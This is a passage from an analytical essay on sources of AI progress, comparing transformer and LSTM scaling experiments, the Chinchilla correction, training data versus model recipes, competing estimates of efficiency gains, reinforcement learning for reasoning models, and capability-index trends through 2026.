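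The share credited to algorithms fell over the years, but that doesn't necessarily mean algorithmic progress plateaued. Tamay Besiroglu, one of the paper's lead authors, says in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4* that algorithms improved at a roughly constant rate while compute grew much faster. The data offer some support for this. When the team estimated separate rates before and after various cut-off years, progress was no slower after the transformer appeared, and if anything slightly faster. However, they didn't have enough data to detect a moderate change.

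They also estimated the value of the transformer itself. Their fit suggests that a transformer has a 5.4% lower reducible loss than other architectures with the same parameters and data. That sounds minor, but loss falls so slowly with compute that the older architectures would need 9.6 times as much to catch up, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. This is equivalent to nearly two years of algorithmic progress, or 23% of the total on a logarithmic scale. (The preprint had 7.2 instead of 9.6.)

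The formula behind this number multiplies the loss of every transformer by the same constant, whatever its size. The estimated gain is therefore nearly the same at all compute budgets, at 8.4 for a model trained with 10²² operations and 9.6 for one trained with 10²⁵. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, this formula could not have shown it.

### Did better algorithms change how much compute developers used?

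All of these estimates assume that the amount of compute and data a developer used was unrelated to how good its methods were. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is unlikely because companies test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on the full training run.

To see why this matters, suppose that model size is unlimited and that the floor E is zero. Taking logarithms of the scaling law then gives

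$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - h(Y-Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

where ε is the amount by which a developer's methods are better than the average for that year. The published data contain L, D and Y but not ε. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit gives the extra data credit for what the methods did. It then overestimates β and underestimates progress. If developers with better methods use less data, because they can win without it, the error goes the other way.

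Developers with better methods could have either larger or smaller datasets. A company with good algorithms may also have good data engineers, and so a larger dataset. But a company that only wants to release the best model can stop adding data once it is ahead. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and publication dates, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The standard analysis gave an average estimate of 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend on how much developers differ from one another, which Whitfill had to assume.

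There is one hint that the estimate is too high. Experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithm fixed put β at about 0.37, whereas the historical data gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is h/β, using 0.37 would make the estimated rate about nine times lower. Over the whole period, this would reduce the total gain from a factor of 22,000 to about 3, because dividing the rate by nine means taking the ninth root of the total.

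That correction is almost certainly too large. Whitfill presents it only as a first pass, and the two values of β could differ for many reasons. For example, most of the historical formulas left out the floor E, which makes the loss seem less responsive to data than its reducible part is. So we should expect a low β even without selection bias.

Still, the objection weakens the estimate for the transformer as well. Converting a 5.4% lower loss into a 9.6-fold saving in compute depends on how fast loss falls with compute. If it fell twice as fast as the fit implies, the same 5.4% would correspond to only about a 3-fold saving, the square root of 9.6. The obvious remedy is to run experiments in which researchers, rather than the market, decide how much compute each algorithm gets.

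### Old and new designs in the same experiment

Gundlach and colleagues did this by rebuilding old designs and training them alongside new ones. The figures here come from the version of their paper revised in November 2026, which differ from earlier ones. They used three kinds of model:

| Model | Design |
|---|---|
| LSTM | One recurrent layer, with settings from before the transformer |
| Retro transformer | Normalisation after each half of a layer, sinusoidal position encoding, GELU and an older learning-rate schedule |
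| Modern transformer | RMSNorm before each half, rotary position encoding, SwiGLU and a newer schedule |

All the models were tiny, and all were trained on the same web text with the same vocabulary. The transformers in the scaling experiments had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and processed 128 tokens at a time. The final experiments took three days on eight processors.

The team began with ablations, putting one old component at a time back into a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The gains below measure how much compute each newer component saved at an easy loss target.

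| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each half instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, both before each half | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Less than 1.05 |

If these savings were independent, the modern transformer would need 3.55 times less compute than the retro one, but it actually needed only 1.33 times less. The ablations overstate the savings because a component from 2017 works worse in a network designed around its successor than it did in its original setting. Multiplying the published gains of many small improvements therefore probably overestimates architectural progress.

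The 1.33 figure is also uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to several model sizes, while a comparison of individual training runs gives 2.7. By either estimate, about five years of adjustments to the transformer's internals saved less compute than a typical developer gains in one year by spending more, since budgets grow about fourfold annually.

At this scale, switching from the LSTM to the retro transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 4.69, and switching from the LSTM to the modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 6.28. Both are far below the historical estimate of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that innovations they didn't test add less than a factor of 10, so the known improvements together would explain a gain of less than 100 for small models. Either the historical estimate is wrong, or something saves much more compute in large models than in small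 ones.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows with compute

The team then trained each design at a range of sizes. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 from the loss, they found that the rest fell as a power of the training compute C:

| Model | Fitted excess loss | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) | 0.067 |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) | 0.089 |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) | 0.093 |

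The exponent measures how quickly loss falls with extra compute. Ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's excess loss and 19% of either a retro or a modern transformer's, so the gap between the LSTM and the transformers widens as compute increases.

How fast it widens follows from the exponents. Suppose the excess loss is $A\,C_T^{-a}$ for a transformer trained with compute $C_T$, and $B\,C_L^{-b}$ for an LSTM trained with compute $C_L$. The two models perform equally well when

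$$A\,C_T^{-a}=B\,C_L^{-b}$$

The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's. Solving the equation for one budget or the other gives

$$\frac{C_L}{C_T}=\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/a}C_L^{\,1-b/a}=\left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/b}C_T^{\,a/b-1}$$

If a and b are equal, the compute terms vanish and the gain is the same at every scale. If a is larger than b, the gain grows without limit, as $C^{1-b/a}$ when C is the LSTM's budget and as $C^{a/b-1}$ when C is the transformer's. The second form is more useful because the large models that exist are transformers. For the retro transformer, a/b − 1 is 0.089/0.067 − 1, or about 0.33, so every tenfold increase in its budget roughly doubles the gain.

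| Compute of the retro transformer | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 29 |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 12,400 |

The first two rows are near the scale of the experiments, and the others extend the fitted curves far beyond it. The third row uses the budget that Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, and the last uses the budget of the largest models of that time. Small-scale measurements agree with the general pattern. For the two loss targets mentioned at the start, the main text of the revised paper gives gains over the LSTM of 6.28 and 26, rather than 7.9 and 29, though an appendix still gives 7.9.

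This explains much of the disagreement with the historical estimate of 9.6 for the transformer. That estimate assumed a constant percentage reduction in loss, which amounts to assuming that a and b are equal. Ho and colleagues did also try formulas in which the exponents change over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as their main one. So the historical data can't settle which picture is right. (The revised paper credits the historical study with a gain of 60 for this switch. That is apparently the 61-fold saving in translation, which the study only cites.)

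The retro and modern transformers have nearly the same fitted exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, which suggests that no change to the transformer between 2017 and 2023 altered how well it scales. However, the difference exceeds the stated margins of error, which are below 0.001. Extended to 1.3 × 10²² operations, it would raise the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one from the measured factor of 1.33 to about 2, and at 10²⁵ operations to 2.7. Later refinements may therefore also help more in large models, but nowhere near enough to rival the original switch to transformers.

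### The Chinchilla correction

The better split between model size and training data that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla also becomes more valuable with scale, but it isn't a change in architecture. In 2020, Kaplan's team recommended that most of any increase in training compute $C$ go to model size, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and tokens as $C^{0.27}$. Hoffmann's team found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because their models were small and because they left some parameters out of the count.

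Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much compute Kaplan's older advice would waste. Assuming Hoffmann's formula for the loss is correct, they worked out the loss of a model that follows Kaplan's advice, then the least compute a well-balanced model would need to match it. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the model that follows Kaplan's advice uses 3.7 times as much compute as the well-balanced one.

They used the original version of Hoffmann's formula, which Besiroglu's team later found to be badly fitted. With the corrected version, the same calculation gives a smaller gain:

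| How to divide 1.3 × 10²² operations | Parameters | Tokens | Gain over Kaplan's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's advice | 50 billion | 43 billion | – |
| Best split, original formula | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 3.7 |
| Best split, corrected formula | 10 billion | 209 billion | 2.4 |

Kaplan's rule also wasn't followed exactly. Gopher, the larger model in the comparison with Chinchilla, was trained on more data than the rule would suggest for its compute budget. By the corrected formula, a model with a better balance of size and data could have matched Gopher with half the compute. Ho and colleagues estimate the gain at a factor of 2 to 4 for the largest models of the time, equivalent to 8 to 16 months of algorithmic progress according to Epoch AI's summary of their study. These estimates agree fairly well, unlike most in this area.

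But the correction's value grows with compute only relative to a developer who still follows the old advice. Once everyone balances model size and data properly, it offers no further gain.

### Dividing up the total

With these pieces, Gundlach and colleagues can break down the gain from the LSTM to a typical notable model of 2023:

| Step | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
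| LSTM to a retro transformer that follows Kaplan's advice | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 | 16% |
| Other improvements, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| All three | About 3,360 | 100% |

The gains multiply, so the total is 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,360 allowing for rounding. Dividing that total into shares requires logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. On a logarithmic scale, the 352-fold gain accounts for 72% of the total. On an ordinary scale the shares are not clearly defined, because a 2.6-fold gain adds more when it follows a 352-fold gain.

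The 352 is smaller than the 1,400 in the earlier table because it is for a transformer that followed Kaplan's advice, which made it less efficient. Multiplying it by the Chinchilla correction gives about 1,300. The 2.6 combines the modern transformer's advantage over the retro one with an assumed doubling from mixture of experts. The team took that doubling from other studies because expert layers are hard to test in tiny models.

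On these figures, most of the gain came from architecture, but only one architectural change, the transformer, mattered much. Using the corrected formula for Chinchilla would raise the transformer's share to about 78% without changing the total, since the experiments measured well-balanced models. The last 12% includes all the architectural refinements described in the previous section that existed by 2023, along with a small contribution from the learning-rate schedule.

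The total is less certain than the shares. Elsewhere the paper gives 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025, but 3,360 is better supported because the fitted curves and the Chinchilla formula come much closer to it at a budget of 1.3 × 10²². The historical estimate of 22,000 is between six and seven times larger. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small improvements could explain the gap, but so could an error in the historical estimate, whose margin of uncertainty easily covers it.

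### Progress compared with what?

Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, rising budgets alone can look like architectural progress. Suppose modern transformers with mixture of experts keep the same design, but each year's model gets 4.2 times as much compute as the last, in line with the trend for notable models. The fitted exponents imply that the gain over an LSTM then grows by a factor of 4.2^0.33, or about 1.6, per year. Gundlach and colleagues calculate 63%. Measured against a dense transformer, meaning one without mixture of experts, the gain stays at a factor of 2, so measured progress is zero.

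| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 × 10²² | 3,360 | 2 |
| 2024 | 5.5 × 10²² | 5,500 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2.3 × 10²³ | 8,900 | 2 |
| 2026 | 9.6 × 10²³ | 14,600 | 2 |

Both columns are correct. The third shows how much compute it would take to get the same result with 2016 technology, and the fourth shows how much the latest design improves on the previous one. To judge whether architecture has plateaued, a reader needs the fourth column, but long-run estimates of algorithmic progress tend to resemble the third.

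A steady historical trend in efficiency is therefore compatible with a plateau. The trend would also slow if budgets stopped growing, even with researchers as inventive as ever, so a slowdown wouldn't prove that there was a plateau. This matters for forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development without much more hardware, because they depend on algorithms improving while compute stays roughly fixed.

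The fourth column is flat because the example assumes an unchanging design, so the argument doesn't show that progress against recent models is zero.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

The figure of 352 depends on extending curves from about 10¹⁷ operations to more than 10²², a factor of over 100,000, so small errors in the exponents can cause very large errors in the estimate. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25% smaller or larger. When they kept the predictions at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the rest of the formula unchanged, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million.

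The first range is a fair picture of the uncertainty. If the exponents are somewhat off, the total could be seven times lower or ten times higher than 3,360. The second range is less worrying than it looks, because when the exponent is changed in that way, the curve no longer fits the models that the team trained. In all these variations, the switch to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction together still account for most of the gain.

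The curves fit the measured points very closely, but those points span a factor of ten or so in compute, and the same curves may not hold over the next five factors of ten. For example, the LSTM's curve might bend upwards if its fixed-size state became the main obstacle in larger models, which would make the transformer's true advantage greater. Nobody is likely to check, since a matching LSTM for 2023 would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as much as the largest models of that year.

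Another possible problem is that the LSTM was badly tuned. Developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but few people have tried to scale LSTMs. In the team's experiments, an LSTM with 3.3 million parameters reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended settings for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Without dropout, it reached 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, an improvement of that size would otherwise take about eight times as much compute, which is more than the whole measured gap between the LSTM and the transformer at the smallest scale.

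The team also tried to improve the LSTM by tuning its learning rate separately at 11 sizes and by adding a second layer, which made it worse at every size. But they kept most other settings from a 2017 study that used much smaller datasets. During training, they traced the LSTM's errors back through only 32 tokens at a time, a common way to save memory, while the transformer could learn from links across all 128. They also left out recurrent designs from after 2018. Better settings would narrow the gap at small scale, and if they also raised the LSTM's exponent, they would reduce the extrapolated gain far more.

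At least for the transformers, another team found exponents close to the value here, between 0.092 and 0.106, using the same tokenizer on slightly different text. But Hoffmann's team obtained 0.154 with different data and a different tokenizer. The exponents are therefore not universal constants, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM could grow faster or more slowly on other text.

Some features of the experiments favor the LSTM. The texts were only 128 tokens long, so an LSTM didn't have to remember much. Kaplan's team had found that LSTMs fell behind mainly on later tokens, so longer texts would probably have shown a larger difference. Counting operations also ignores the LSTM's slow, step-by-step training, so its practical disadvantage in a large training run would be greater than the difference in operation counts.

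### After 2023

The experiments cover only methods from 2023 and earlier, so they omit the linear attention layers, learned residual streams and sparse attention that have since changed the largest open models. They also treat mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain, although newer models use hundreds of small experts instead of a few large ones. Gundlach and colleagues note that better ways of increasing the number of experts might produce gains that grow with scale. If so, the fourth column of the table above would no longer be flat.

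Historical data haven't filled this gap. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many models and tests on a common scale of capability and looks for newer models that do better with the same training compute. Its direct estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units of capability per year. Too few suitable models were trained with different amounts of compute to show whether the gains depend on scale. Even with more models, such comparisons would combine gains from architecture with those from better data and training methods.

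The best evidence on recent designs comes from companies' own tests, such as the Qwen team's test of learned residual streams in a 25-billion-parameter model. That test found a real gain at a far more realistic size than 29 million parameters. But a test at one size can't show whether the gain would grow, stay constant or disappear in a model a hundred times larger. In the LSTM experiments, the saving was sixfold at the smallest scale and grew much larger as scale increased, and it took training runs with many amounts of compute to see this.

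## How much did data, compute and training methods contribute?

Since 2019, better training data has probably saved more compute than all the changes to model design and optimisers combined. Since late 2024, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning and from models that reason at length before they answer, and neither needed a new architecture. By most measures, capability has risen faster since then than before.

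### The case for data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", their term for whatever compute can't explain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge argues that a large part of this remainder comes from better data. His main example compares two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. Their architecture and training setup are practically identical, he writes, but Qwen3 performs far better. A model trained on Llama 2's kind of data would need orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3.

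Llama 2's training data was mostly lightly filtered web pages. Qwen3's also included huge amounts of synthetic data (text written by other AI models), such as mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on such text, with similar results. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, phi-3-mini scores 117 with 3.8 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 2 scores 114 with 70 billion. The uncertainty in both scores is larger than the gap, but even a tie would be remarkable for a model about one-eighteenth the size.

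Developers also spend heavily on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labelled data, each have revenues of around $1 billion, and Millidge believes most of this comes from the large AI laboratories. The money pays for doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and for replicas of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, in which models can practise using a browser.

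Millidge offers no measurements and describes his case as "theoretically just vibes". He also points out that the new data closely resemble the tests. Llama 2 would probably do better than Qwen3 on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark includes them. Some of the measured progress therefore comes from training data that better match the tests. Millidge thinks the need to cover so many skills one at a time suggests that current systems lack an ability to learn that general AI would have, and this has moved him towards longer timelines.

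### Old and new data in the same experiment

Millidge suggested training an old and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. An experiment from September 2026 came close to this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose one openly documented model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained models using the combinations of recipe and text, with budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations.

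The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in optimisers, starting values and learning-rate schedules as well as architecture. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on scrapes of the whole web and uses a trained classifier to select the most useful pages. The researchers couldn't compare losses because the training text varied, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, and calculated how much less compute the newer versions needed to match the older ones.

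| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 3.7 |
| Training data | 1.51 | 12.0 |
| Both together | 1.57 | About 15 |

The two separate gains multiply to 44-fold, but the measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold. This seems odd given the finding that improvements in score are nearly additive. At 3.16 × 10¹⁸ operations, the sum of one number for the recipe and one for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores.

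Additive scores lead to multiplicative gains only if every combination benefits equally from extra compute. Suppose a combination scores Δ points above the 2019 baseline at the same budget, and gains s points from each tenfold increase in compute. It can then match the baseline with

$$\text{gain}=10^{\Delta/s}$$

times less compute. With invented numbers, this gives:

| Combination | Points above baseline (Δ) | Points per tenfold compute (s) | Gain |
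|---|---|---|---|
| New recipe, old data | 2 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Old recipe, new data | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Both new, same slope | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| Both new, steeper slope | 6 | 5 | 16 |

The scores add up in both of the last two rows, but the gains multiply only in the second-to-last. A model with a steeper slope loses points faster as its budget shrinks, so it falls back to the baseline's score sooner. Noise in the benchmark, or overlap between the effects of better data and better recipes, could also explain the shortfall in the last row.

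How much data contributed depends on whether the data or the recipe is improved first. If the data are improved first, they contribute a factor of 12 and leave about 1.25 for the recipe. If the recipe is improved first, it contributes 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the data. On a logarithmic scale, data account for roughly nine tenths of the joint gain in the first case and half in the second. Architecture's share is smaller than the recipe's, because the recipe also includes the optimiser and the learning-rate schedule. This agrees with the earlier evidence that refinements to the transformer have saved a factor of between two and five.

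The largest of these training runs used about a millionth of the compute of the largest models of 2023, and the relative contributions could be different at that scale. Carefully chosen text helps a small model a lot because its capacity is limited, while a large model can tolerate poorer text. Strict filtering might also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times. The researchers also warn against concluding that design work hardly mattered. They think it mainly helped by making larger training runs possible, because it kept training stable and memory use manageable. A comparison at a small, fixed compute budget doesn't measure that benefit. Grouped-query attention, for instance, adds nothing to the gains measured in this experiment, although it makes large models much cheaper to use.

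### An accounting of the savings since 2018

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, reaches a similar conclusion by a rougher method. He says he has no experience training language models and offers his numbers as guesses. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he credits better learning algorithms with perhaps a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of 2 to 3 to mixture of experts and less than 1.5 to the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and thinks newer tricks they didn't test might add another factor of 2.

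Byrnes lists three other sources of progress in efficiency. Forms of attention that need less compute, and methods for adapting a model from short texts to long ones, made long contexts practical. He considers this very important but can't quantify it. Better data raise benchmark scores, also by an unknown amount. Engineering work makes fuller use of the processors, and might make a system 20 times as efficient as a hasty first version. These gains are limited because a processor can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

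Large training runs have not moved steadily towards that ceiling. A commenter on the essay collected figures for five runs from 2019 to 2025, which achieved 30% to 55% of their processors' theoretical speed. The most recent, for Meta's Llama 4, reached 39%. Larger clusters lose more time to communication between processors, so engineers have to keep finding improvements to keep that percentage steady.

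The same commenter cited Gopher as evidence that Byrnes was underrating algorithms. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, this 2021 model matched two model families from 2023 with about a tenth of their compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, and comparing finished models can't separate the effect of algorithms from the effect of data.

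Byrnes also checked his guesses against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. By Karpathy's figures, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, whereas training nanochat costs $73. Byrnes suggests how this 600-fold saving might break down:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
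| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering | 2.5 |
| All four | 600 |

He chose factors that multiply to exactly 600, so nanochat shows only that his breakdown is possible. The total is more informative. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is 100-fold over seven years, or a factor of about 1.9 a year, even with data and engineering included. That is well below the rates that AI companies and forecasters usually give, at least for models at GPT-2's level.

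### Four times a year, or ten?

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that training efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds improvements that make training 1.2 times as efficient, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times.

Byrnes finds this hard to believe. Fourfold growth each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years, and he thinks even a cautious reading of Amodei's remarks implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold. He suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice. For example, a company might run its processors at 60% of their theoretical speed, buy more of them, drop to 40% because of communication delays, and then work its way back to 60%. The company could call the recovery a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but an outsider who multiplied that gain by the growth in processors would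 overestimate total progress, because efficiency had only returned to its earlier level.

Other commenters pointed out that Amodei was describing the rate in 2025, not the average since 2018. In an earlier paper, his team had estimated a factor of 1.68 a year. Six years at 1.68 followed by one at 4 would give a total gain of about 90-fold, which is much closer to what Byrnes can account for. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up that much, because easy improvements were more plentiful in 2020. But many more researchers now work on the problem. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether progress has accelerated, and the estimates since 2018 don't settle that.

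Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who led the historical study of language models discussed in the previous section, gives an even higher estimate. His best guess is that better software of every kind, including data and post-training, reduces the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He says this seems fishy, because it would imply a million-fold gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar algorithms. He attributes much of the gain to better data and thinks growing budgets made a few older inventions more valuable.

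*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest estimate in the range. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls.

| Estimate | Gain per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 1.3 | Learning algorithms since 2018 |
| Experiment of September 2026 | 1.57 | Model recipes and pretraining data |
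| Amodei | 4 | Model design and efficient use of hardware, in 2025 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | All software, mostly in pretraining |
| Ho | 10 | All software, including post-training |
| MIRI | 60 | The cost of catching up with earlier models |

The rates are so far apart partly because they measure different things. Matching an existing capability is easier than reaching a new one because of distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, preserved 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which the small model depends on. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities without raising the highest level anyone has reached. It can't explain all the fast estimates, though, since some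 of the studies tried to exclude distilled models.

For the question of an architectural plateau, only the top row comes close to measuring the right thing, and even that row includes optimisers.

### Learning from checkable answers

Most of these estimates largely miss the main change since 2024, which was the growth of reinforcement learning in post-training. In this method, the model attempts a task and the training process makes successful attempts more likely. It works best where a program can check the result:

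1. The model receives a problem, such as a mathematics question with a known answer or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests.
2. It writes several attempts, each with a chain of thought before the answer.
3. The checker gives each attempt a reward r, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
4. The training program compares each reward with the average and adjusts the parameters, so that the tokens in better attempts become more likely and those in worse attempts less likely.

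In GRPO, the version that DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, the strength of the adjustment for attempt i depends on

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of all attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one gets −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing.

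The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. Millidge credits better pretraining data with making language models good enough to find some correct answers without help. According to Ho, the same training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. This makes reinforcement learning another improvement that depends on scale. It is also hard to classify as an improvement in either data or algorithms, because the model produces its own training examples.

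Models that have gone through such training and write out long chains of thought are called reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of the first, o1, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1's scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much as it actually used. Across several models and benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times as much, although the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on.

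Ho and Berg think this gain is plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That could be true if the historical estimate of the transformer's gain is right, but not if the much larger estimate extrapolated from small experiments is right.

The gain also varies a lot between tasks. Reasoning models did far better than their predecessors in competition mathematics but hardly better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Still, only about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection showed essentially no improvement. The collection may overstate how much reasoning models improved, because benchmarks tend to consist of questions with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train on.

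### Better training or longer thinking?

A reasoning model does better partly because of its training and partly because it generates more text before answering. The training is a one-time expense, while the extra text adds to the cost of each use.

To separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed was the same model with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking. Without it, the model achieved about half of the compute-equivalent gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, so Ho and Berg credited half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. However, even without extended thinking, its answers were two to three times as long as the older model's.

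A reanalysis from October 2025 corrected for the difference in answer length. It plotted the newer model's scores against answer length in tokens, drew a trend line and measured how far below the line the older model fell. This gap shows how much the training helps when both models write equally long answers.

| Benchmark | Improvement at equal length | Improvement from writing more | Share from writing more |
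|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| MATH, level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On these figures, most of the improvement comes from extra computation that must be repeated for each answer, which costs up to 30 times as much as before for the mathematics questions. The training may still have mattered a great deal, because it taught the model to make good use of a long chain of thought. The analysis also relies on a single pair of models, and how they are related is a guess. It is better evidence about how costs divide between training and answering than about what caused the improvement.

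### Has capability plateaued?

Single benchmarks are poor instruments for long-run trends, because early models score near zero on them and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining many tests, nearly 40 of them at its launch according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It relies on S-shaped curves of the form

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

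where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Two models can then get comparable values of θ even if they took different tests, as long as other models connect those tests. On the resulting scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150.

| Model | Date | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
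| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The best score rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's analysis of data up to September 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a new record of 174 points for Claude Fable 5.2. Extending the trend since September 2024 to mid-November gives 168, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174, so the new score is at the top of the interval. This is strong evidence against a slowdown, though one model isn't enough to establish a second acceleration.

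The date of the first acceleration is less clear. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, five months before o1 appeared. If that date is right, reasoning models can't have started the acceleration on their own, but the estimate is based on so few leading models that it could easily be off by several months.

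Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: the index, a combined mathematics score, and the length of tasks that models can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR. The fourth, WeirdML, showed steady progress but no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts at an unusual programming task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Because the other three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, progress in general capability may have accelerated less.

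The index also has no natural unit. The essay *General capability* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. "Twice as fast" is therefore partly a product of the scale. The upward trend is much harder to attribute to the scale, because newer models keep passing tests that older ones failed.

Evidence from real work shows slower progress than benchmarks do, but no plateau. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's data to argue that popular forecasts greatly overestimate how long a task AI can handle in practice, and that the gap is growing. If he is right, forecasts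 that extend benchmark trends will be too early. His argument is about how fast AI is improving and does not imply that improvement has stopped.

### How much of this came from more compute?

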